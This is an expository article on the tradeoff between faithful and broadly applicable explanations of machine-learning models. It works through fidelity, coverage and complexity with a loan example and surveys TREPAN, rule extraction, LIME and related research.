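# The tradeoff between faithful and broadly applicable explanations of learned models

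## What faithfulness and breadth mean for an explanation

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A bank can fit one to its past loans, and a hospital can fit one to its scans. A language model is fitted to an enormous amount of text. Such models often work well but are hard to understand, because they compute their answers from millions or billions of numerical weights, few of which mean anything to a person on their own. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to explain them with something simpler, such as a small decision tree, an if-then rule, a short formula, or a few sentences that the model itself writes about its answer.

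A short explanation can usually match a model closely on a few inputs or roughly on many, but it can rarely match closely on many. This is the tradeoff between faithfulness and breadth. Describing it precisely requires careful definitions, because researchers in this field use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found this inconsistency by collecting the formulas behind the terms.

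### A loan model and four quantities

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an AI system as a function f that maps each input x to an output f(x), and an explanation as a second function, g, that approximates f and that people can interpret. A decision tree or a rule specifies g directly. A list of important features or a paragraph of prose does not by itself yield a prediction, so the reader has to work out what it implies. In those cases, g is the function from inputs to predictions that the reader infers from the explanation.

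A bank might use a model that decides loans from three yes-or-no facts: whether the applicant's income is high, whether their debt is low, and whether they are older than a fixed age. The model approves the loan when at least two of these are true and denies it otherwise. The three facts give eight types of applicant, which this example assumes are equally common. The model approves four of them, the type with all three facts true and the three types with exactly two true.

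Now suppose the bank offers the explanation "high income, so approve". It has a region R of inputs to which it applies (the applicants with high income) and a prediction g(x) for everyone in that region (approval). Pick an applicant x at random. The explanation's coverage is the chance that it applies at all:

coverage = Pr( x ∈ R )

Its precision is the chance that the prediction is right, given that the explanation applies:

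precision = Pr( g(x) = f(x) | x ∈ R )

Half of the applicants have a high income, so coverage is 50%. The model approves three of the four types of high-income applicant and turns down the fourth, younger applicants with high debt, so precision is 75%.

Fidelity is the share of matches over some stated set S of inputs, on all of which g makes a prediction:

fidelity = Pr( g(x) = f(x) | x ∈ S )

If S is the region R, fidelity and precision are equal. For models that output a number rather than a yes or no, researchers use an average error instead of the share of matches.

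Complexity is the size of the explanation. For a set of M rules, one common count adds up the conditions in each:

complexity = |r₁| + |r₂| + … + |r_M|

where |r₁| is the number of conditions in the first rule, and so on. For a linear formula the usual count is the number of non-zero weights. What Subhash and colleagues want complexity to capture is the mental effort of understanding an explanation, but they concede that the computable definitions come down to size of one sort or another.

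Four explanations of the loan model compare as follows.

| Explanation | Conditions | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Approve" | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| "High income, so approve" | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| "High income and low debt, so approve" | 2 | 25% | 100% |
| Three two-condition rules, "otherwise deny" | 6 | 100% | 100% |

Over the first three rows, each added condition halves coverage and raises precision by 25 points. The two-condition rule is perfectly precise because high income and low debt together determine the outcome, whatever the applicant's age. The last row lists all three pairs that determine the outcome (income and debt, income and age, debt and age). It is correct for every applicant but three times as long as the two-condition rule.

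The two-condition rule has a precision of 100%, and the one-condition rule has a precision of 75%. But if we add "otherwise deny" to each, so that both apply to all eight types, both have a fidelity of 75%. The extra condition removed the errors where the rule applied but did not improve fidelity over the whole population. A precision figure from a narrow method and a fidelity figure from a broad one measure different things and should not be compared directly, but published results mix the two freely.

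In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) made coverage an explicit third quantity alongside fidelity and complexity. A surrogate is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complicated one. In one experiment, they trained a neural network on a toy dataset with two features, chose a point to explain, and drew circles of various sizes around it. They sampled 2,000 points from each circle and fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's outputs at those points. As the circle shrank, the classifier matched the network better, until the gains levelled off. The weight on the first feature also went from positive to negative as the circle shrank. A wide and a narrow explanation of the same decision can therefore differ on whether a feature counted for or against it, even when both are fitted correctly.

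They also point out that one can keep shrinking the region until a simple explanation is accurate but hardly useful. There is some evidence that breadth helps people. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes an earlier experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth") of explanations of a recommendation system. These properties are closely related to precision and coverage, respectively. Completeness was important for participants who were trying to build an accurate picture of the system.

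### Matching the outputs and matching the reasons

All of these quantities depend only on the model's outputs, not on how it computes them. For example, three banks could use different programs to apply the same lending policy. One program counts the favourable facts, another checks the three pairs in turn, and the third looks the applicant up in a table with eight rows. All three make the same decision for every applicant, so any given explanation has the same fidelity to each program.

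Faithfulness is a broader idea than fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. They observe that researchers infer faithfulness from fidelity by assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, but they do not assess that assumption. The three banks are a reason to doubt it, at least if "reasoning" means the steps of the computation. An explanation that implies a different output from the model's cannot be a correct account of how the model reached its output, but an explanation that implies the same output can still be wrong about the reasoning.

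Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) draw the same distinction in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*. They call agreement in predictions external fidelity and agreement in the decision process internal fidelity, and they note that external fidelity does not guarantee internal fidelity.

This can matter a lot to the person who gets the explanation. Suppose the loan model uses the applicant's postcode but not their income, and in the bank's records everyone in a few postcodes has a high income and nobody elsewhere does. An explanation in terms of income then has perfect fidelity on the records. But it is bad advice, because an applicant who gets a pay rise without moving will get the same decision. Only an input unlike those in the records, such as a well-paid applicant from a low-income postcode, would show that the model doesn't use income.

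Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a language model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers test faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. When Sun trained models to do better on one such measure for chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, their scores on the other measures did not consistently improve. Fidelity is a narrower notion than faithfulness, but two people who compute it on the same inputs will get the same number.

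Plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, is a separate property. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction. They also use an imaginary case to argue against judging explanations by how much they help users. A system highlights words in a text to explain its answers, but it picks random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights don't show which words mattered to the model.

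### Prediction as a test of understanding

If an explanation is something that lets a person predict a model's outputs, the obvious way to test it is to have people predict them. Simulatability is how well they do this. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) used the word for a property of the model itself, that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. More recent work measures how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. In *ConSim* (2025), which uses a typical procedure, participants first get a description of the task and may also get a general explanation of the model. They then see examples with the model's answers, which may come with explanations, and finally new inputs without answers. The score is the share of the model's answers that they guess correctly.

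*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods on people in this way, using text and tabular data, and found clear improvements in only two cases. Users' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them, which is one more reason to treat plausibility separately from the other properties.

Language models now often take the participants' place because people are slow and expensive, but they can predict many of the studied model's answers without explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) balanced their test inputs so that the model under study had got half of them wrong, so a simulator that just solved the task correctly would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators that had seen only the task description and class names scored above 70%, evidently because they shared many of the model's mistakes.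 Adding explanations usually changed the score only a little.

For example, someone who hasn't read the explanation of the loan model, but assumes that banks lend only to people with high incomes, already predicts 75% of its decisions. A simulatability score therefore means little until we subtract what the observer would have scored without the explanation.

### Why length has to count

Nothing so far requires a choice between faithfulness and breadth, and the last row of the table has both. Any model is itself an explanation with perfect fidelity and full coverage. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) notes that one can always give a perfectly complete explanation of a neural network by revealing all its mathematical operations and parameters. Such a list even gets the reasoning right, in the sense that it contains every step.

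A full copy of the model is too long for anyone to use as an explanation. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) estimates that a person reading at normal speed, day and night, could read about 4 billion bits in a year. A language model with 7 billion parameters, very small by the standards of 2026, takes up 28 billion bits even after compression to 4 bits per parameter. Reading it would take seven years without sleep, and the reader would not remember it, since the world record for reciting the digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233 thousand bits.

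The tradeoff therefore exists only when complexity is limited. If an explanation may use at most k conditions and must cover at least a share c of the inputs, raising c can never improve the best achievable precision, because every explanation that meets the stricter demand also meets the looser one. Raising k can never worsen it. In the loan model, two conditions allow perfect precision on a quarter of the applicants, but at most 75% on all of them. Two conditions can check at most two of the facts, and for half of the applicants those two facts point in opposite directions, so the unchecked one decides. Six conditions allow perfect precision on all applicants. Real models can seldom be explained fully with so few conditions. Rao proves that an explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input, though a difference on one input may matter little.

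An explanation's size is only a rough measure of the effort needed to follow it. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* cites an experiment on house prices in which people found longer explanations harder to simulate, but also work in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable. Trees are an awkward case because, as *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* notes, the whole tree can be far larger than the path that any one input takes through it. For example, a tree for the loan model needs five questions, but no applicant answers more than three.

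The size of an explanation also depends on its format. The loan model takes six conditions to write as if-then rules. It takes three weights to write as a formula that gives each favourable fact one point and approves at two points, and one sentence to describe in English. The gap between formats grows quickly with the number of facts. For a model that approves when at least 11 of 21 facts hold, the complete set of approval rules contains 352,716 rules with 11 conditions each, while the English sentence is no longer than before.

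That sentence avoids the tradeoff for this model, but it is short only because the model happens to count. If the bank's model had a few hundred irregular exceptions, the sentence would have to list them or be wrong about them. Prose can also stay short and broad by being vague. "The bank considers income, debt and age together" applies to every applicant and contains no error, but a customer who reads it still cannot tell who will get a loan.

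The methods that researchers have built and measured therefore raise two questions. The first is how much fidelity a method loses as its explanations become broader, if they must stay short enough for people to use. *Explaining Explanations* recommends judging a method by its whole tradeoff curve rather than by one favorable point. The second is whether some format, perhaps the natural language in which models now explain themselves, avoids the tradeoff or only moves the loss to where the usual measurements do not detect it.

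## TREPAN: one decision tree for a whole network

The broadest kind of explanation makes a prediction for every input a model could receive. The standard early example is TREPAN, an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* in 1995. It takes a trained neural network, a model built from layers of simple units that each add up weighted inputs, and produces one decision tree that imitates it. Every input follows a path through the tree to a leaf, which gives a class, so coverage is always 100%. An evaluation therefore has to measure how often the tree agrees with the network and how large the tree must be to reach that agreement.

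### Reading the weights or querying the network

Many earlier methods derived rules from the network's weights. Craven's (1996) thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, illustrates this with a unit that has five yes-or-no inputs, weighted 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The unit switches on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than 9. If the first two inputs are on and the fifth is off, the sum is at least 10 whatever the other two are, so the rule "first and second but not fifth" has no exceptions.

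In a network with several layers, these methods extract rules for each unit and then combine them. They usually assume that every unit is either fully on or fully off, which is often false. Their rule sets also tend to grow with the number of units, even when the larger network computes nothing more complicated. Craven adds that none of these methods let the user trade fidelity for simplicity in a controlled way.

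Decompositional methods use a network's weights to explain it. Pedagogical methods, including TREPAN, use only the network's outputs, so they work on any classifier. However, a tree that matches the network on some inputs may not match it on others.

### How the tree grows

TREPAN first runs the network on its training examples and records the outputs. These outputs replace the true labels, because the tree should imitate the network's mistakes too. The tree starts as a single leaf that gives every example the same class. TREPAN then repeatedly replaces a leaf with a test that leads to two new leaves.

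Choosing a good test requires many examples. A program that learns a tree from a fixed dataset has fewer examples to choose from as the tree gets deeper, but TREPAN can generate new inputs and run the network on them. In the 1995 experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test, so if only 60 training examples reached a leaf, it generated another 940. Each generated input has to satisfy all the tests on the path to that leaf. Within those limits, TREPAN picks each feature's value at random, according to how often the values occur in the training data. It picks each value separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur in practice, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

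The tests are M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M of N listed conditions are true. The loan model approves applicants with at least two of three favourable facts, so a single 2-of-3 test reproduces it exactly, whereas a tree that checks one fact at a time needs five tests. TREPAN builds each rule greedily, starting with the single condition that best separates the network's classes. It then tries adding conditions one at a time, either keeping M the same or raising it by one, and continues while the separation improves.

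To decide which leaf to replace next, TREPAN gives each leaf n a score:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the leaf's class matches the network's output. The score is therefore the share of all inputs that the tree gets wrong at that leaf. A leaf that 40% of inputs reach, with 95% fidelity, scores 0.02. A leaf that 10% of inputs reach, with 60% fidelity, scores 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first. But a leaf that only 1% of inputs reach can score no more than 0.01 even if it is always wrong, so TREPAN may never expand it.

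TREPAN has two stopping rules. A leaf becomes permanent once it is very likely that the network gives nearly all inputs there the same class. In the 1995 experiments, this meant a less than 5% chance that the most common class made up under 95% of those inputs. The user also sets a maximum number of tests, 15 in those experiments. This limit on complexity creates the tradeoff. Because TREPAN adds one test at a time, a single run also produces all the smaller trees along the way, so one can plot their fidelity against their size.

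### Fidelity, accuracy and size

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that start the reading of a gene), recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and predicting US Congress members' parties from their votes. They measured fidelity on a test set of ordinary records that neither the network nor TREPAN had used. The sizes below are averages over several trees.

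| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Tests in tree | Conditions in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 |

These are good results for trees that fit on a page. TREPAN's trees were also more accurate on all four tasks than trees from C4.5, a popular program that learns directly from the data, although the difference on promoters could be due to chance. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5's tree had 155 tests and was slightly less accurate than TREPAN's tree, which had 10.

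Accuracy is a poor guide to fidelity, however. On the promoter task, the tree is only three points less accurate than the network, but it misrepresents the network on the 14.3% of test examples where the two disagree. Because there are only two classes, either the tree or the network must be right in each disagreement, and the accuracy gap implies that the network is right in about 60% of them and the tree in about 40%.

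In his thesis, Craven allowed up to 31 tests per tree, used at least 10,000 examples for each test, and added two more tasks. Fidelity ranged from 89.1% to 96.8%. On one of the new tasks, predicting which syllables of English words carry stress, fidelity rose steadily as the tree grew. But for a network that forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, the first test brought fidelity to nearly 80%, and the next 30 added almost nothing.

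Craven also ran a version of TREPAN that sampled all possible inputs evenly instead of following the training data. Fidelity on the test examples was considerably worse in three of the six tasks, because the algorithm used its limited number of tests on inputs that rarely occur. Although a TREPAN tree makes a prediction for every input, its high fidelity comes partly from concentrating on the common ones.

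### Deeper networks and longer rule sets

The networks in the 1995 experiments had at most 40 hidden units, the units between the input and the output. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested whether M-of-N rules could describe convolutional networks, which recognise images by sliding small filters across them. They looked for rules that predict whether a unit is on from the units in the layer below, and they scored each rule R with a loss:

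L(R) = E(R) + β × C(R)

E(R) is the share of test inputs on which the rule is wrong about the unit. C(R) is the complexity of the rule on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. They calculate it by writing the rule out as plain if-then rules and counting the conditions, so a 2-of-3 rule counts as six conditions, where Craven and Shavlik would count three. β sets how heavily complexity weighs against error. They raise β from zero to see how much accuracy each layer's rules lose as the rules get shorter.

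In the final layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, cutting the rules' complexity from 0.7 to 0.06 lowered their accuracy only from 99.6% to 98.7%. The inner layers were much harder to describe. In the second layer of another version of this network, cutting the complexity from 0.144 to 0.053 raised the error from 6.1% to 9.6%, and some error remained in the inner layers however long the rules became. That version had an unusual training procedure, and even its final layer had no accurate rules of any length.

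These error rates are for each layer separately, given correct values from the layer below. Explaining the output in terms of pixels would require chaining the rules together, and the errors would accumulate. The accurate rules for the final layer avoid this problem only because they refer to hidden units, so applying them requires running the rest of the network. Odense and d'Avila Garcez tentatively conclude that rule extraction may be impractical for the hidden layers. But they searched only for M-of-N rules, and not exhaustively, so better descriptions may exist.

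Others did extract rules for whole deep networks, sometimes thousands of rules for one network, as Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023) note in *CGXplain*. On a particle physics dataset, a leading decompositional method called ECLAIRE produced 392 rules with 1,513 conditions and had a fidelity of 87.4%. Hemker and colleagues' method, CGX, reached 91.5% with about 7 rules and 12 conditions. CGX penalises every extra rule and condition while it searches. It then looks in the hidden layers for patterns that predict where its rules fail, and adds a new rule only if fidelity goes up. So even when one method extracts a long rule set from a network, a better search may find a short one.

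### Rule extraction in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods extend rule extraction to larger models and new kinds of model. Bologna, Boutay and colleagues (2025), in *Fidex and FidexGlo*, extracted rules from convolutional networks, with conditions on the brightness of single pixels. Their algorithm finds a rule for each training image and aims for the rule to match the network's output on every training image it covers. It then selects rules, starting with those that cover the most images, until every training image is covered. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) does something similar for a simple type of network that classifies the items in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. *ReasonX* (2026) includes an example closer to TREPAN, a single decision tree that imitates an XGBoost model, which is a large collection of trees.

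| Model explained | Source | Fidelity | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, handwritten digits | Bologna and colleagues | 96.4% | 6,082 rules |
| Image network, happy or unhappy faces | Bologna and colleagues | 93.1% | 6,765 rules |
| Image network, cracks in buildings | Bologna and colleagues | 99.3% | 1,104 rules |
| Graph network, Cora dataset | *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules* | 90.7% | 77 rules |
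| Graph network, PubMed dataset | *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules* | 99.9% | 31 rules |
| XGBoost model | *ReasonX* | 92.1% | one decision tree |

Fidelity is about as high as it was in the 1990s, but the explanations differ greatly in size. The rules for handwritten digits have 5.5 conditions each on average, or about 33,000 conditions in total, which is too many for anyone to read as an explanation. Many rules are also narrow. One rule for happy faces covered 27 of the 28,709 training images, although one for cracks covered 4,549. A global explanation of this kind can be little more than a large collection of local ones. The graph results are another reason not to assume that the model is what makes an explanation long. On PubMed, an earlier method called LogicXGNN needed 153 rules and reached only 69.7%.

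Rule sets also have a weakness that trees don't. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a set of rules as consistent if some network could obey all of them, and exhaustive if they leave at most one possible output for each input. A decision tree that gives every input exactly one class meets both conditions. The rules that Bologna and colleagues extract can fail both, because some test images match no rule and others match rules for different classes. When the matching rules conflict, the algorithm keeps those that agree with the network. A reader without the network's answer can't do that, so the fidelity figures may overstate how well a reader could predict the network from the rules. About 75% of the face test images are labeled "unhappy", so always answering "unhappy" would probably match the network on roughly that share, and the fidelity figure for faces should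 be compared with that baseline.

There is less evidence for language models. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extracts rules from language models that judge whether a text is harmful. Each rule gives a verdict if one concept is present, even when certain others are present too. For one of these judges, fidelity ranged from 71% to 98% across five datasets, so it depends heavily on which texts the judge receives. *J-Miner* (2026) applies rule extraction to language models fine-tuned as classifiers. It derives a ranked list of yes-or-no variables from the model's internal layers, fits a rule to the top K, and measures fidelity on held-out texts for different values of K, which gives a tradeoff curve.

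Some recent work still uses accuracy to judge fidelity. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports rules with an accuracy of 92.6% to 94%, extracted from neural networks with an accuracy of about 95% to 96%, and treats the small gap as a sign of high fidelity. This is unsafe because two models with similar accuracy can err on different examples. On the promoter task, the tree and the network differed by three points in accuracy but disagreed on 14.3% of the examples.

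### What one fidelity figure hides

Even a properly measured fidelity figure counts all disagreements equally. Craven used TREPAN on a network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. The network estimated the value of stopping at the next floor and the value of continuing, then chose the action with the higher value. A tree with four tests agreed with it about 90% of the time. Most of the disagreements came when the two values were almost equal, so the choice hardly mattered. A tree that went wrong only in emergencies could have much higher fidelity but be far worse.

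The fidelity figure also applies only to the kind of input used to measure it. The lift tree's fidelity stayed between 89% and 92% under three patterns of passenger traffic, although TREPAN had seen data from only one. Fidelity can fall further on other kinds of input. Odense and d'Avila Garcez replaced the final layer of their digit network with M-of-N rules and tried 1,000 adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make the network fail. The original network got every image wrong, but the rules got 376 right. The two must have disagreed on at least those 376, so fidelity was at most 62.4%, even though this type of rule was 99.6% accurate on ordinary images.

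On a given set of inputs, a tree's overall fidelity is the average fidelity of its leaves, weighted by how many inputs reach each leaf. A tree with 95% fidelity could agree with the network 95% of the time at every leaf, or it could agree on all of the inputs at leaves that receive 90% of them and only half the time on the rest. TREPAN estimates the fidelity of each leaf while it builds the tree, but the published results give only the average.

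In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) extracted ordinary decision trees from neural networks on 25 datasets, without the extra inputs that TREPAN generates. Fidelity on test data averaged 88.3%, but was only 71.5% on a dataset of sonar signals. Estimates of a leaf's fidelity based on the training examples that reach it were too high by 6 percentage points on average, and by 19 on the sonar data. The researchers therefore set aside a third of the training data to correct these estimates. This almost eliminated the average error and gave each leaf a range for its fidelity.

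Johansson and colleagues applied this to a network that predicts whether a molecule blocks a certain liver enzyme. Drugs that block this enzyme can interfere with other drugs. One leaf covers molecules that score low on a standard measure of how readily they dissolve in fat rather than water. The network almost always predicts that these will not block the enzyme, and the leaf's fidelity is between 96% and 100%. Another leaf covers molecules that score higher on this measure and have a certain share of carbon atoms with only single bonds. Its fidelity is between 45% and 66%, and Johansson and colleagues label it "indecisive". A chemist with a molecule of the second kind should not rely on the tree, even if its average fidelity is high.

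## LIME: a simple model fitted around one input

A chemist whose molecule lands in an unreliable leaf of a global tree needs an explanation of the model's answer for that one molecule. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) provides one. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) required an explanation to match the model only near one input. They hoped that even a very crooked decision boundary would be nearly straight up close, so a short formula could follow it there. They acknowledged that features that matter near one input may not matter elsewhere.

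### From one input to a formula

LIME first describes the input in parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are its words, and for an image they are patches of similar pixels. The model itself may work with something else entirely, such as long lists of numbers that stand for words. LIME then takes four steps:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the input by removing parts at random (deleting words or greying out patches).
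2. It runs the model on each copy and records the probability the model gives to the class of interest.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a linear formula to the recorded probabilities, using only a few of the parts and giving close copies the most influence.

Formally, the explanation of an input x is the formula g, from a family G of simple formulas, that minimises

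L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g matches the model f near x, and Ω measures the complexity of g. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for formulas with up to K non-zero weights and to infinity for longer ones, so K is a hard limit on length. The first term is a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies z:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

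Here z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts the copy keeps, D is a distance, and σ is the width of the weighting. Finding the best K parts would take too long, so LIME picks them with a standard approximate method and then fits their weights. Using 5,000 copies, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees.

In one example, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME put large weights on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The weights on these few words were enough to show that the classifier would fail on other text. Ribeiro and colleagues also tried LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any one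 text, so they knew which words an explanation should include. LIME found over 90% of those words on average.

A linear formula can still mislead near the input it was fitted around, because it adds up effects that may overlap. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gives the example of an image that a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. LIME gave the two most important patches weights of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first patch visible, the probability was 77%. Revealing the second as well raised it by 4 points, although its weight would predict a rise of about 30.

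### The width sets the breadth

The width σ determines how much each copy counts. If σ is 0.75, a copy at distance 0.75 gets a weight of 0.37 and a copy at distance 1.5 gets 0.02. If σ is 100, both get a weight of almost 1. The width therefore controls how broad the explanation is, just as K controls how long it is. A reader can find K by counting the weights in the fitted formula, but can't work out σ from it.

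The loan model shows how much this can matter. It approves a young applicant with high income and low debt because two of the three facts are favourable. Here f is 1 for approval and 0 for denial, and all eight types of applicant serve as the altered copies. A narrow width gives substantial weight only to the applicant's own type and the three types that differ from it in one fact, while a very wide one weights all eight equally.

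| Width | Income | Debt | Age | Mean squared error, nearest four types | Mean squared error, all eight types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Wide | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

On the narrow formula, age is irrelevant. On the wide one, it matters as much as income. Both are the best linear fit to the same model for the same applicant. The narrow formula is exact nearby and poor elsewhere, while the wide one is slightly wrong everywhere, including for the applicant it is supposed to explain, whom it scores at 0.75 instead of 1. (If one counts any score above a half as approval, the wide formula becomes the point-counting rule and gets all eight decisions right.)

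Most users never choose a width, so LIME uses its default. According to Sokol and Flach, this is 0.25 for images and 0.75 for tabular data. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) gives the tabular default as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) note in *s-LIME* that the 0.75 is given without explanation. When they varied the width for a random forest that classifies wines, raising it to 100 changed the ranking of the features, and lowering it to 0.1 made every weight zero.

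The zeros arise because LIME draws its samples without regard to σ and weights them afterwards. A very small σ therefore leaves almost all the weight on the original input, and no one can fit a slope to a single point. Gaudel and colleagues instead draw the samples from a region whose size depends on σ. For a deep network that classifies the light curves of stars, this raised the average fit from 0.44 to 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a constant. It did little for tree-based models, whose output is flat in small regions and then jumps.

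Sampling widely can also make a "local" explanation less faithful near its own input than far away. Laugel and colleagues showed this on the half-moons data, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, one for each class. LIME's boundaries for three scattered points all had similar slopes, although the model's boundary ran in a different direction near each point. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured the effect by fitting a simple classifier to random samples around each of 50 points on the boundary of a neural network trained on the same kind of data. The classifier's mean squared error was 0.054 over all the samples but 0.109 over those within a distance of 0.3 from the point. Only about 4% of samples from his sampling distribution fall that close, so errors there barely affect the average.

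### The same input at many radii

Poyiadzi and colleagues avoid this problem because they fit and test each surrogate inside the same sphere around the input. The sphere's radius sets the size of the neighborhood, as the width does in LIME, but all points inside the sphere have equal weight and points outside it have none. The shrinking-circles experiment, in which the fit improved and one weight changed sign, also used the half-moons data.

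They then repeated the experiment to see how much of the result was due to chance. For each of many radii, they fitted 500 linear classifiers, each to a fresh draw of 200 points instead of the earlier 2,000, so that differences between draws would show. Average accuracy again generally fell as the radius grew, with slightly more spread, and one weight still went from negative to positive. The change of sign therefore comes from the model and the radius, not from one particular sample. But at the radius where the average weight crosses zero, some of the 500 classifiers must have a positive weight and others a negative one, so the sign in any single surrogate fitted there depends on which points were drawn.

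Suppose the feature were income. The formula fitted to the small circle gives income a negative weight, so higher income goes with denial among applicants very like this one, while the formula fitted to the large circle gives it a positive weight, so higher income goes with approval across applicants in general. Each weight correctly describes the trend in its own region, but can mislead a reader who applies it elsewhere. An auditor who treats the narrow formula as general will report that the model penalises income, which is false for most applicants. An adviser who applies the wide formula to this applicant will recommend a small rise in income, which could make approval less likely. The fidelity score doesn't reveal the auditor's error, because it was measured only on the small circle, where the narrow formula scores very well.

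The other two experiments also varied complexity. On the circles data, where one class surrounds the other, Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted decision trees to a neural network. Trees with no size limit matched the network well at every radius and became simpler as the radius shrank. The researchers also capped the trees at depths of four and one. A tree of depth one can make only one straight cut, which cannot separate a ring from its centre but can roughly follow a short piece of the ring.

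The third dataset, on diabetes, had more features. Here Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted linear classifiers with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, and relaxed the penalty step by step. As the radius shrank, accuracy tended to rise and the number of non-zero weights began to fall, so explanations that covered a smaller region tended to be both more faithful and simpler. All these results come from small datasets and from points spread evenly through a sphere, which would need far more samples in higher dimensions, as they acknowledge.

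### When a neighbourhood is too small

Shrinking the neighbourhood can improve the fit, but it can also leave an explanation that is uninformative about other inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers the extreme case, in which the explanation is the exact slope of the model at one point, and asks whether a user who knows the slope can rule out any behaviour on other inputs. They cannot if they otherwise know only that the model is a smooth function, because one can bend such a function in a tiny region around the point, giving it any slope there, without changing its output on any given sample of other inputs. The slope becomes informative once something limits how fast it can change. A very local explanation therefore needs a statement about how stable it is before it supports any conclusion.

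The other reason is overfitting, where a formula fits the examples it was built from but not new ones. LIME can largely avoid this, since it can query the model on as many samples as it likes. Some later methods, such as MAPLE, fit every local explanation to one fixed set of realistic inputs, and a small neighbourhood may contain only a few of them. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, proved a bound for this case. With high probability, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor,

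error on new inputs ≤ error on the m inputs used for fitting + ρ × R

The error at an input is the average squared mistake from using the explanations generated for nearby points to predict the model's output at that input. R measures how flexible the simple formulas are, and it typically shrinks like 1/√m. The factor ρ increases as the neighbourhoods overlap less, from 1 if they all coincide to √m if none overlap.

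With 10,000 inputs, √m is 100. If the neighbourhoods are completely separate, ρ is also 100 and cancels the benefit of having so much data, so the bound gives no guarantee. If ρ grows only like m to the power 0.2, it is about 6, and the last term is about sixteen times smaller. Widening the neighbourhoods lowers ρ but raises the fitting error, because each formula has to fit a larger region. In *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, Nagarajan and Li (2021) connect this to the model's complexity. The more complicated the model is, the smaller and more separate the neighbourhoods in which linear formulas can approximate it.

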